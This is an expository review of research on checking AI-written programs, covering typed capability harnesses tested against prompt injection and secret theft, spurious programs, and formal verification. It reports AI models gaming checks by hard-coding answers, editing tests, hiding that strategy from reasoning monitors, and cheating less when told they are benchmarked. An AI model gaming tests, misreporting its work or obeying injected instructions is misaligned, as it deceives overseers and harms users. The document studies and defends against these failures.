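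4. If the check succeeds, TACIT runs the snippet and returns its output to the agent, with any secrets hidden.

The compiler runs in "safe mode", which removes features of Scala that could make the compiler lose track of a capability. These include unchecked type casts, which tell the compiler to treat a value as a different type without proof, and reflection, which looks up code by name while the program runs. Safe mode is in a sense a restricted sublanguage like DrugClaw's, but its purpose is to keep the types reliable. It allows loops, classes and functions that take other functions as arguments.

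Rejecting the whole snippet also prevents half-finished work. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later system from the same research group, gives the example of a program with a balance of 100. The model has to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a number. It writes the subtraction correctly but then returns a sentence. Python would change the balance before it reached the mistake. The Scala compiler rejects both lines, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again. This protection covers only errors that the compiler can find. If a program runs and, halfway through, tries to open a file outside its directory, its earlier actions have already happened.

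### Does it keep secrets?

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a directory of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They wrote 12 ordinary tasks, some of which required the confidential files, and combined each with 10 attacks that hid hostile instructions in material the agent would read. They also wrote 11 malicious requests, in which the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to be authorized to see them. They ran the resulting 131 trials twice for each model, once with secrets in the `Classified` wrapper and once with secrets as plain text. The table shows the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

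| Model | Trials | With the wrapper | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with hidden instructions | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with hidden instructions | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

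Few of the requests were malicious, so the totals understate how often the unprotected models leaked secrets to a hostile user. MiniMax M2.5 leaked them in 8 of the 11 malicious requests. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the overall difference is only two trials. Even 131 trials without a leak would be compatible with a leak rate of about 2%, if we treat the trials as independent. The type rule itself is therefore the best reason to expect no leaks, and the trials are mainly evidence that the software applies it correctly.

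The agents completed at least as many of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper as without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's lower score without the wrapper may be an artefact of their setup, because Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

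TACIT was also tested on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and attacks involving banking, office work, Slack messages and travel. Only one attack in about 1,900 trials counted as successful. In that trial, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had planted a recommendation for another. This broke no rule because the policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user.

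Zhou and colleagues ran a harsher test of a similar system, ELBA, which uses the language Haskell. Four recent models had resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's Slack attacks even without any policy, so these attacks could no longer show whether the policy helped. The researchers therefore changed the software so that, whenever part of the agent read a hostile instruction, it received that instruction as its task. Without a policy, 16% to 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With one, all 735 attempts failed for every model. (Their policy uses both types and checks at run time, so the compiler doesn't deserve all the credit.)

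### The cost in completed tasks

A harness must let the agent do its work as well as block attacks. Odersky and colleagues compared typed Scala programs with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. They ran each task ten times with three models, and all three did slightly better with Scala in both settings, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, they tested only MiniMax M2.5, which solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with its usual tools, a difference of five problems.

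Depending on the model and the setting, between 0.32% and 7.93% of the snippets on τ²-bench needed a retry, and usually only one or two. The compiler normally took less than a second. These are good results for an experimental feature that models have rarely seen in training. However, the functions for the airline and the shop return ordinary values rather than wrapped ones, so the test is better evidence of the overhead of writing typed code than of the overhead of working with data the model is not allowed to read.

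AgentDojo does use wrapped data, and the results there are more mixed. Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task scores as comparable to those of CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks where data came from while a program runs, but each system sometimes scored much higher than the other. With one model, CaMeL completed 81.4% of the office tasks and TACIT 52.9%. With another, CaMeL completed 1.4% of the travel tasks and TACIT 64.3%.

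Later results from the same group are less encouraging. In LACUNA, a running program can call the model to write another piece of the program, and the compiler checks each new piece in the same way. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks on τ²-bench, compared with 90.0% for tool calls. That is about 55 more failed tasks, though the paper calls the results "on par". The compiler rejected 22.4% of this model's snippets on shop tasks. For a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it rejected 3.2% on shop tasks but 89% on telecom tasks. LACUNA also changes how the agent manages a conversation, so type checking may not explain the whole gap.

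Strict policies can also forbid actions that a task requires. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the models completed 494 to 558 of the 735 tasks without a policy and 294 to 351 with one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such a policy could still serve as a conservative filter, with a person deciding on the actions it blocks.

### What the guarantee leaves to trust

TACIT treats the hosted model, the code it writes and everything it reads as potentially hostile. Its guarantee depends on the Scala compiler, the TACIT library, the software that runs the compiled program and any local model that handles secrets. An error in any of these could leak a secret.

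Scala's documentation describes capture checking as "still highly experimental and unstable". Researchers have proved that the underlying type system is sound, and *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof for an extension of it. These proofs cover mathematical models of the type system, so they do not rule out compiler bugs. Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode needs a further soundness argument.

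The library matters because it contains code that the safe-mode rules do not cover. A programmer can mark a module with `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler will then let agents call it without checking the code inside. Scala's official guide, *Safe Mode*, gives the example of an email function that asks the user for confirmation before sending anything. Agents can use this function but not the mail program behind it. If the programmer forgot the confirmation step, the compiler would not report an error. TACIT's reusable code is only about 1,000 lines long, so a person can realistically review it.

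Odersky and colleagues exclude three kinds of problem from the guarantee:

- **Wrong results.** The agent may misunderstand the task or make a mistake in its logic.
- **Timing and similar channels.** A pure function could take longer if a secret begins with a certain letter, for example, and anyone who measured the delay would learn something about the secret.
- **External commands.** Once a program starts another program, Scala's types no longer apply, and the only limit is the list of allowed commands.

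They recommend allowing only specific safe external commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. They give sbt, a Scala build tool, as one example of a safe command. This choice is questionable because sbt runs code from the project's build file, so an agent that can edit that file could change what the command does.

### Permitted and correct programs

The exclusion of wrong results follows from the kind of question the compiler answers. Let A be the set of actions that a policy allows, and let S be a specification that relates the data D to an acceptable result. For a program z, the two properties are

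```
permitted:  for every D, actions(z, D) ⊆ A
correct:    for every D, exec(z, D) satisfies S for D
```

The first formula leaves out the result, and the second leaves out the actions. TACIT would run a Scala version of the faulty board program even under the strictest possible policy, because the program needs no capabilities. But it would reject a program that prints an API key when a user asks for it, even though that answer is correct.

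A wrong program can also do damage within its permissions. The airline functions in TACIT's tests include `cancelReservation`, which takes a reservation number as text. The compiler checks that the agent supplies text, but would accept any customer's number. Zhao and colleagues write that "well-typed is not correct" and that the protection is only as tight as the permissions a developer grants. Eight attacks succeeded in about 1,900 AgentDojo trials with LACUNA, which fits their warning that an attacker may persuade a model to misuse a capability its task needs.

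The compiler also rejects some harmless programs. In one of TACIT's tests, an agent wrote a function that printed the first five lines of a file from the sample data, which it was allowed to do. But the agent had declared the function's file parameter as a value without capabilities, so the compiler rejected the call that passed in a real file. A false rejection like this usually leads to a retry, since the agent can correct the declaration.

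### What a fuller specification adds

More detailed types can let a type checker reject more incorrect programs. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that compiles a bibliography and must take every entry from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create them. The agent can sort and filter the entries but cannot add an invented one. It could still fill the bibliography with real papers on the wrong subject.

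Some rules concern the order of actions. The agent language in *ETAS* (2026) lets developers specify which operations an agent may request and in what sequence. A rule might require a payment to come after an approval. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer argues for formally verifying an agent's whole workflow before it runs. Odersky and colleagues summarise this proposal as using a solver to check conditions that must hold before and after each step.

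A full specification also describes the result. For the boards, it would say that

```
long + short = total
long − short = diff
```

A verifier can then try to prove that the program satisfies both equations for all values. The correct program sets `short` to (total − diff) / 2 and `long` to `short` + diff, which satisfies both. The faulty program sets `long` to total / 2 + diff. The first equation then requires `short` to be total / 2 − diff, so the boards differ by 2 × diff instead of diff, and the proof fails. A test with two equal boards would have missed this error, because the faulty formula is correct when the difference is zero.

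Proofs of this kind used to take years of work. *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann on seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 for each line of code. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines.

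AI has since made proofs much cheaper. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that by October 2026, agents had proved every theorem in the VeriContest benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, also used AI agents to write and verify practical security software, including cryptography and the TLS 1.3 protocol for secure connections.

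However, VeriContest and the benchmarks by Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specifications. For a new task, someone has to write one, and *SWE-Proof* (2026) found that getting it to match the request was the main obstacle to verified fixes for real software problems. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) found that a program can pass verification because its specification omits some of the requirements. A maths function can be specified in a few lines, but a good summary of a contract would be hard to specify. Odersky and colleagues therefore present types as a "lightweight middle ground".

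Even a correct specification may leave out a requirement that everyone takes for granted. In tests for *P³* (2026), the formal specifications set no limit on running time, and agents sometimes wrote programs that met them but took exponential time, so a small increase in input size could multiply the running time.

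## Right answers from wrong programs

Few generated programs come with a formal specification. Usually, someone runs the program and compares the result with a known answer. This catches the board program that returns 7, but not one that ends with `return total - 2 * diff`. For a total of 10 and a difference of 2, that line returns the correct answer, 6, but subtracting twice the difference from the total does not generally give the length of the longer board. The program `return 6` also passes, without calculating anything. Both programs are spurious because neither expresses the calculation the question requires.

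### Testing on changed inputs

The simplest way to expose a spurious program is to run it on other data.

| Program | Total 10, difference 2 | Total 14, difference 2 | Total 20, difference 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return (total + diff) / 2` | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| `return total - 2 * diff` | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| `return 6` | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With a total of 14, the longer board is 8, so the second program is wrong. With 20 and 4, it is right again. Its formula, total − 2 × diff, gives the same answer as the correct one, (total + diff) / 2, whenever the total is five times the difference. Doubling both numbers keeps that ratio, so someone who tested the program that way would not find the error.

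The tester also needs the right answer for the new data. That is easy for two boards, but for a question about a large database someone may have to look it up. The test also has to use data on which the program's mistake changes the answer. In the example from Liang and colleagues, a program confuses place of birth with place of death. Testing it on someone who died in their birthplace would not expose the mistake, but testing it on Abraham Lincoln would, because he was born in Hodgenville and died in Washington.

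### Why training on answers rewards spurious programs

Spurious programs do more damage when a model learns from them. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) studies this with SCONE, a dataset in which a system carries out five instructions in a row on a simple scene. The training data include the scene before and after the instructions, but no programs.

In one part of SCONE, the scenes show people in coloured shirts and hats. Suppose an instruction tells the man in the yellow hat to move to the left of the woman in blue. The first program below is correct and the second is spurious:

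```
move(hasHat(yellow), leftOf(hasShirt(blue)))
move(hasShirt(red), 1)
```

The second program moves whoever has a red shirt to position 1. In this scene, that happens to move the same man to the same place, so both programs earn the full reward. A network that learns from the second program will start to associate "yellow hat" with red shirts.

The number of possible programs multiplies with each instruction. Even five ways to write each of five actions would give 3,125 programs with the same result. Guu and colleagues calculated that this part of SCONE has more than 10^15 well-formed programs. Across their experiments, they found an average of at least 1,600 programs per example that produced the right final scene, almost all of them spurious. They expected the problem to be worse in a general-purpose language such as Python.

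One reason training tends to favour spurious programs is that the search mostly finds programs to which the network already assigns a high probability, and an untrained network assigns higher probabilities to short programs. In the notation that Guu and colleagues used, the spurious program above has four tokens and the correct one has six. If the network chose evenly among ten tokens at each step, the spurious program would be 100 times as probable. The search would probably find it first, and training would then raise its probability, making the next search even more likely to find it.

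The other reason is that the usual training methods weight each successful program by its current probability. A spurious program that is 100 times as probable as the correct one gets about 99% of the update, even though both earned the same reward.

However, across many examples, the correct programs translate "yellow hat" the same way, while the spurious ones follow no consistent pattern, so their effects partly cancel out. This helps explain why networks can learn from answers at all.

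Guu and colleagues added some randomness to the search, so that it would also try less probable programs, and made the weights more equal. If q(z) is the usual share of the update for a successful program z, the new share is

```
q_β(z) = q(z)^β / Σ_z′ q(z′)^β
```

where the sum covers all the successful programs that the search found. With β = 1, the shares in the example stay at 99% and 1%. With β = 0.5, they become about 91% and 9%, and with β = 0 they are equal. Equal shares can still leave one correct program outnumbered by many spurious ones, so the method continues to depend on agreement across examples.

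For the scenes with people, the new method got the final scene right 46.2% of the time, compared with 32.5% for ordinary beam search. In another part of SCONE, it did no better than REINFORCE, which also trained the Neural Symbolic Machine (37.1% against 37.3%). This fits the explanation, because programs in that part can refer to objects only by position, so there are fewer ways to pick out the right object by accident.

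One training example shows how misleading the reward can be. The ordinary method gave 88.7% probability to a spurious program that referred to a person by position, while the new method spread its probability over several programs, including correct ones. The ordinary method had the higher expected reward on this example, but on new scenes its programs referred to people only by position, never by shirt or hat.

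### Several data sets for each question

The risk of a lucky answer is greatest when there are few possible answers. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues, 2017) uses a dataset of sentences about pictures of coloured shapes. Every answer is either true or false, so a program unrelated to the sentence has an even chance of being right.

Each sentence in this dataset comes with four pictures, so Goldman and colleagues rewarded a program only if it gave the right answer for all four. This cuts the chance of a lucky success from 1/2 to 1/16. When they rewarded each picture separately, accuracy on the development set fell from 85.7% to 58.2%, barely above the 55.3% that a system would get by always answering "true". Consistency, the share of sentences for which a system is right about all four pictures, fell from 67.4% to 11.2%.

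A chance of 1/16 is still high when a search tries many programs, because about 60 out of 1,000 unrelated programs would pass all four pictures. Programs that are nearly right, such as one that looks for any yellow object when the sentence mentions a small yellow one, pass even more often. Four pictures were not enough by themselves, as a network trained from scratch with the stricter reward reached a consistency of only 7.1%.

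Goldman and colleagues also pooled evidence from different sentences. They replaced particular colours, shapes and numbers with general categories, so that "exactly 3 yellow squares" and "at least 2 blue circles" took the same form. They wrote programs by hand for 106 of these forms and used them to generate training examples. During training, the software also recorded which general programs had earned rewards on other sentences of the same form, and suggested those programs again. A spurious program therefore had to earn rewards on many sentences to keep being suggested.

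### Consistency between related sentences

Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, compared the programs themselves across related sentences. "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object" share a long phrase, which the correct programs should handle in the same way. Gupta and colleagues gave a program an extra reward if the functions it used for the shared phrase matched those in successful programs for the other sentence. A spurious program can get four answers right by luck, but it is less likely to match these functions as well.

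Gupta and colleagues had to change the programming language before this could work. The old language had special shortcut functions, which meant that the same phrase had to be written differently in different programs. For example, "there is a tower" required one function in a sentence about a tower with exactly one block, and another in a sentence about a tower with a black item on top. They replaced the shortcuts with a general function for filtering boxes.

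On the hidden test set, consistency rose from 64.3% for the best earlier system to 74.0%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the new language. On the public test set, the language alone raised consistency from 61.3% to 69.6%, and adding the extra reward raised it to 71.0%. This suggests that spurious programs are partly a problem of language design. If a language makes the correct program awkward to write, the search is more likely to end up with a different one.

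### Voting on behaviour

Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, used changed inputs without needing any new answers. They assumed that correct programs for a sentence behave alike on other pictures, while spurious ones go wrong in different ways. For each sentence, they took all the programs that had given the right answers and ran them on about 80 other pictures. If m_j is the most common result on picture D_j, the score of program z is

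```
s(z) = (1/n) · Σ_j 1[exec(z, D_j) = m_j]
```

which is the share of the n pictures on which the program agrees with the majority. Programs that contained the functions suggested by the words in the sentence had more weight in the vote. Lee and colleagues then removed every program with a score below 0.8. For a sentence about at least one black item touching the bottom of a box, this removed a program that required two such items, which had scored 0.58.

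Adding the filter to a version of the system by Gupta and colleagues raised average test consistency from 74.0% to 75.2%. On WikiTableQuestions, accuracy rose only from a published 44.5% to 44.8%. Lee and colleagues labelled the programs for 30 training sentences by hand. Nearly everything the filter removed was spurious, but 60% of the spurious programs remained. Raising the threshold to 1.0 would have caught 82% of them, but it made the trained system less accurate. Lee and colleagues suspect that a strict filter removes too many good programs early in training, when the candidates are still poor.

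A vote also fails when most of the candidates share a mistake. For the sentence "There are 2 black blocks", the programs with a perfect score included one that tests for at least two black objects and another that tests only whether any object exists. Every picture contains objects, so the second program is always true. Its perfect score means that the majority result was also "true" for every picture, so the vote could not tell the two programs apart. The program for exactly two black objects, which Lee and colleagues considered correct, scored 0.62, below the threshold. Goldman and colleagues had treated "at least two" as the right reading of such sentences, so even people who inspect the programs may disagree about which one is spurious.

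### Six ways to solve a maths problem

These remedies are all for small networks that learn from scratch, while large language models can already write code. In *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025) examined whether the programs that such models write for maths problems use the relevant mathematics. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and StarCoder2 15B on the harder part of ASDiv, a collection of school word problems, and on MATH500, which goes up to high-school competition level.

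They defined six classes after studying 300 programs. Every example below except the board program is meant to find the smallest number divisible by both 4 and 6.

| Class | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Calls a relevant library function | `return math.lcm(4, 6)` |
| Primitive | Uses basic arithmetic, because the problem needs nothing more | The correct board program |
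| From scratch | Writes out what a library function would do | A hand-written version of `lcm` |
| Brute force | Tries every possible answer | Tests 1, 2, 3 and so on until both 4 and 6 divide the number |
| Disorganised | Mixes steps that do not fit together | Uses a variable it never defined |
| No logic | Gives a result without the steps | `return 12` |

Al-Khalili and colleagues call the first three classes grounded in mathematics and the other three ungrounded. To sort all the programs, they trained a decision tree, a simple classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests. The tests use only counts from a program's structure, such as the number of function calls, imports, loops and unused variables. On programs held out from training, the tree's labels matched the human labels 81% of the time. Labels from OpenAI's o3-mini, which classified the same programs from a description of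 the classes, matched 73% of the time. The tree identified only 16% of the disorganised programs.

The table shows the ungrounded share on ASDiv, followed by the percentage of correct answers in each class.

| Model | Ungrounded share | Conceptual | Primitive | From scratch | Brute force | Disorganised | No logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 90.5 | 96.5 | 86.3 | 77.7 | 93.7 | 85.7 |
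| GPT-4 | 26% | 86.0 | 86.0 | 100 | 68.4 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7% | 91.5 | 78.3 | 89.4 | 100 | 60.0 | 100 |
| StarCoder2 | 29% | 48.0 | 44.4 | 76.4 | 47.6 | 30.7 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 43% | 35.7 | 48.1 | 37.5 | 53.7 | 33.3 | 57.5 |

Some of these figures are based on very few programs. GPT-4o-mini's surprising 93.7% for disorganised programs comes from only 16, and the tree had misclassified 14 of them. The tree's overall error rate of 19% is also larger than the ungrounded share for GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5, so those shares are only rough estimates.

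StarCoder2 did better when its programs skipped the reasoning (61.5%) than when they called a relevant kind of library function (48.0%). Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern. Al-Khalili and colleagues examined 20 library-call programs from these two models. In 18 of them, the library function worked correctly but used the wrong mathematical concept for the problem. The other two copied information from the question incorrectly.

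Al-Khalili and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the answers they gave without any steps. The models may instead have worked out those answers in their hidden activations, and a reader cannot tell which from a bare number in a program. The result also does not show that skipping the steps helps, because a model may skip them mainly on problems that are easy for it.

Three of the models, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 and StarCoder2, also attempted MATH500. They wrote about half as many conceptual programs as on ASDiv, and about twice as many ungrounded ones. StarCoder2 got 46.1% right when its programs contained no logic and only 10% when they used library calls. For Qwen2.5 the figures were 62.5% and 48.6%, and for GPT-4o-mini they were almost equal. Many of GPT-4o-mini's no-logic programs contained reasoning, but only in comments.

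Brute force does not really belong with the other ungrounded classes. The following program solves the board problem by trying every whole number:

```
for long in range(total + 1):
    if long - (total - long) == diff:
        return long
```

The loop returns 6 for a total of 10 and 8 for a total of 14, and the test inside it matches the condition in the question more directly than the formula does. With a total of 11 and a difference of 2, the answer is 6.5, so the loop ends without returning anything. But unlike `return 6`, a search like this gets its answer by checking the condition in the question.

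One of the no-logic programs is closer to the spurious formula for the boards. A model asked for the least common multiple of 4 and 13 wrote `lcm = 4 * 13`, with a comment that the two numbers have no common factor. The answer, 52, is right, but the same method would give 24 instead of 12 for 4 and 6. The condition that makes the shortcut valid appears only in the comment, so the program does not check it.

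### Hard-coded answers in newer models

These five models are old, and the more recent ones among them wrote fewer ungrounded programs. However, newer models are increasingly trained as the Neural Symbolic Machine was, with rewards for answers that software can check. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), most open reasoning models are based on this method. The survey cites a review's argument that the method effectively eliminates reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task), because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Spurious programs are a good reason to doubt this. The interpreter runs `return 6` correctly, and a check that looks only at the result will accept it whenever the correct answer is 6.

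Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found this weakness in models from the GPT-5 family. Each task describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a general rule in a logic language, and software checks whether the rule gives every train the right label. In a small example where the eastbound train has a red car, the first line below is a proper rule and the second is a shortcut:

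```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
eastbound(train0).
```

The first line means that any train with a red car goes east, and the second means only that train0 does. Both pass the check because train0 is the only eastbound train. Helff and colleagues then renamed all the trains and cars but kept their colours and other properties. The general rule still works, but the shortcut fails because no train is called train0 any more. This changed-input test needs no new answers, because the renamed trains keep their direction labels.

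The results for the 250 hardest tasks show how misleading the original check can be. The last column is the total of genuine solutions and shortcuts.

| Model | Genuinely solved | Shortcuts | Would pass the original check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 task | About 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 tasks | About 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 tasks | About 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 tasks | About 5% |
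| GPT-4o | 1% | None | About 1% |

Under the original check, GPT-5 nano would have scored well above GPT-5, even though it found a general rule for almost none of these tasks. More computation also led to more shortcuts. Over all 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained on checkable rewards. Their comparison between models is only moderate evidence for this, because two OLMo-3 models with this kind of training took no shortcuts and they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, one with the original check and one with the renamed trains. The copy trained with the original check began to take shortcuts about halfway through, and by the end its reward was about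 3.5 points (out of 10) higher than it would have been with the renamed trains. The other copy showed almost no gap at any point. Goldman and colleagues used the same kind of remedy with four pictures.

In ordinary code, the equivalent is hard-coding the test answers. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function for recognising prime numbers to reject 7. A model could pass only by breaking the instructions, and leading models of the time often did. Some edited the tests, and others added a special case, such as a line that returns "false" whenever the input is 7. Making the tests read-only prevented the edits but not the special cases. Hiding the tests prevented nearly all the cheating, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks.

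Visible tests can also help legitimately, by clarifying what the code should do. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) found that models solved more programming tasks when the prompt included the tests, even if the instructions described them as for evaluation only. A higher score with visible tests is therefore not evidence of cheating by itself.

More recent results suggest that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (May 2026) reported that every frontier model tested exploited gaps in its instructions, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often. It also found that training for reasoning substantially increased the rate. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex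 tasks.

### Finding and counting the defects

Even a program that is right for the wrong reasons has an advantage over a bare answer, because its defect is in the text, where other people and ordinary software can look for it. If the model had given only the answer "6", they would have no formula to test with a total of 14.

Software can also look for such defects in thousands of programs at once. To do this, Al-Khalili and colleagues counted loops and function calls, and Helff and colleagues renamed trains. In the code-repair experiment by Jia and colleagues, the models passed nearly all the visible tests by the end of training but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The gap arose because many of the programs were tables of the expected answers, which simple pattern-matching rules detected. After standard training, the models almost never revealed this strategy in their written reasoning,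 so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed most of it. Training methods that made the strategy more visible in the reasoning did not stop the models from using it.

Shortcuts are harder to detect when they look like real solutions. In one of the train tasks, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule, with a variable for the train, but the rule consisted of a list of particular cars. A quick reader or a search for bare lists could easily miss this. The renaming test catches it because the test depends only on how the rule behaves.

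*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal test that shows why it helps to check a model's code as well as its account of that code. The tasks offered a tempting shortcut, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the low rate may not carry over to ordinary use. In one task, telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. The runs marked as cheating at first looked like mistakes by the grading software, because the model's descriptions of its solutions seemed honest, but the numbers in those descriptions differed from the numbers in the code.

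## From the question to the program, and from the result to the reply

A model usually performs two translations around a program. Before execution, it turns a question in ordinary language into formal text, and afterwards it turns the result into a reply. The interpreter checks neither of them. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, set out the whole route for yes-or-no questions that a logic solver can decide:

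```
question → formula → verdict and certificate → answer in words
```

The model writes the formula, a step called formalisation. The solver then looks for a setting of the variables, each to true or false, that makes the formula true. Its verdict is "sat" (satisfiable) if there is one and "unsat" if there is none. The solver also returns a certificate, which is evidence that a small separate program can check. The certificate is a setting that works if the verdict is "sat", or a proof that no setting works if it is "unsat". If the formula is small, the checker can confirm "unsat" by trying every setting. Finally, the model reads the verdict and writes the answer, a step Huang and Deng call narration.

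| Link | Performed by | What the certificate guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Question to formula | Model | Nothing |
| Formula to verdict | Solver | The verdict is correct for this formula |
| Verdict to answer | Model | Nothing |

Suppose that the model's formula leads to the right verdict with probability f, and that the reply gives the conclusion that follows from the verdict with probability n. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance of a right answer is

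```
P(right) = f · n + (1 − f) · (1 − n)
```

The second term is there because a yes-or-no question has only two answers, so two errors cancel out. With f = 0.9 and n = 0.95, the user gets the right answer 86% of the time. A better solver cannot raise that figure, because the certificate has already removed the solver's errors.

### A certified wrong answer

Suppose an alarm sounds only if a door is open, and a door is open. Does it follow that the alarm is sounding? No, because the alarm may be silent while the door is open.

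Let a mean that the alarm is sounding and d that a door is open. To find out whether the conclusion follows, the solver looks for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If there is no such case, the conclusion follows. The correct formula is

```
(¬a ∨ d) ∧ d ∧ ¬a
```

where ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The part in brackets is the first premise: either the alarm is silent or a door is open. The formula is true when a is false and d is true, so the verdict is "sat" and the conclusion does not follow.

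Now suppose the model reads "only if" as "if". The first premise then says that the alarm sounds whenever a door is open, and the formula becomes

```
(a ∨ ¬d) ∧ d ∧ ¬a
```

The checker can go through all four cases:

| Alarm sounding | Door open | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | d |
| No | Yes | a ∨ ¬d |
| Yes | No | d and ¬a |
| Yes | Yes | ¬a |

Every case fails, so the solver returns "unsat" and the system answers that the alarm must be sounding. The certificate is valid, but for the wrong formula. A person could catch the mistake by comparing the formula with the English sentence, but neither the solver nor the checker receives that sentence.

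### The condition attached to the guarantee

*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) is one of the best-known systems of this kind. A language model translates a problem into one of four formal languages, a solver for that language works out the answer, and either a fixed rule or a language model turns the solver's output back into words. This improved results on five logic datasets by an average of 18.4% over chain of thought. Pan and colleagues describe the reasoning as "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct".

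"Faithful" covers two properties here. The first is that the written steps actually produce the answer. A solver ensures this even when the translation is bad, because it cannot bypass the steps. The second is that the formal text means the same as the question, and the condition matters for this property. The second alarm formula has only the first property.

Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2023, depends on the same condition. According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), it translates a question into a chain of symbolic steps and passes them to a deterministic solver, such as a Python interpreter or a planner. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) presents the method as a response to unfaithful chains of thought and notes that the problem-solving stage can produce an explanation of its steps. Those steps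 still start from the model's translation of the question.

Translation can easily omit facts that seem too obvious to write down. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* describes a problem about whether Harry gains knowledge. The translation leaves out that Harry is a person and that *Walden* is a book, so the solver returns "uncertain", although a human reader would fill in both facts without noticing.

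When the solver cannot run a formula, Logic-LM sends the error message back to the model and asks for a correction. This helps with mistakes of form, such as a variable the formula doesn't introduce properly. The misread "only if" produces no error message, so it would not trigger this kind of repair.

### Mistakes that disappear in translation

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) measured the formalisation of steps in mathematical reasoning. Some researchers want to check chains of thought by translating each step into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and then having a prover try to prove it. The check only works if a false step is still false after translation.

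Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors. A language model made a subtly wrong version of each step, and a panel of three models judged that 97.8% of these changes had worked. The systems under test, called autoformalisers, translated both versions into Lean statements, and a separate prover tried to prove or refute each one. The autoformaliser has introduced an error if the prover refutes its translation of a correct step, and has removed an error if the prover proves its translation of a wrong step. Cornish and colleagues call the second case silent correction.

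In one example, x was a number satisfying 3^x = 5, and the altered step contained 51 instead of the correct 45. An autoformaliser called Kimina declared x as a real number for the correct step but as a natural number for the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic any claim about such a number is trivially true. The prover could therefore prove the altered statement even though it contained the wrong number.

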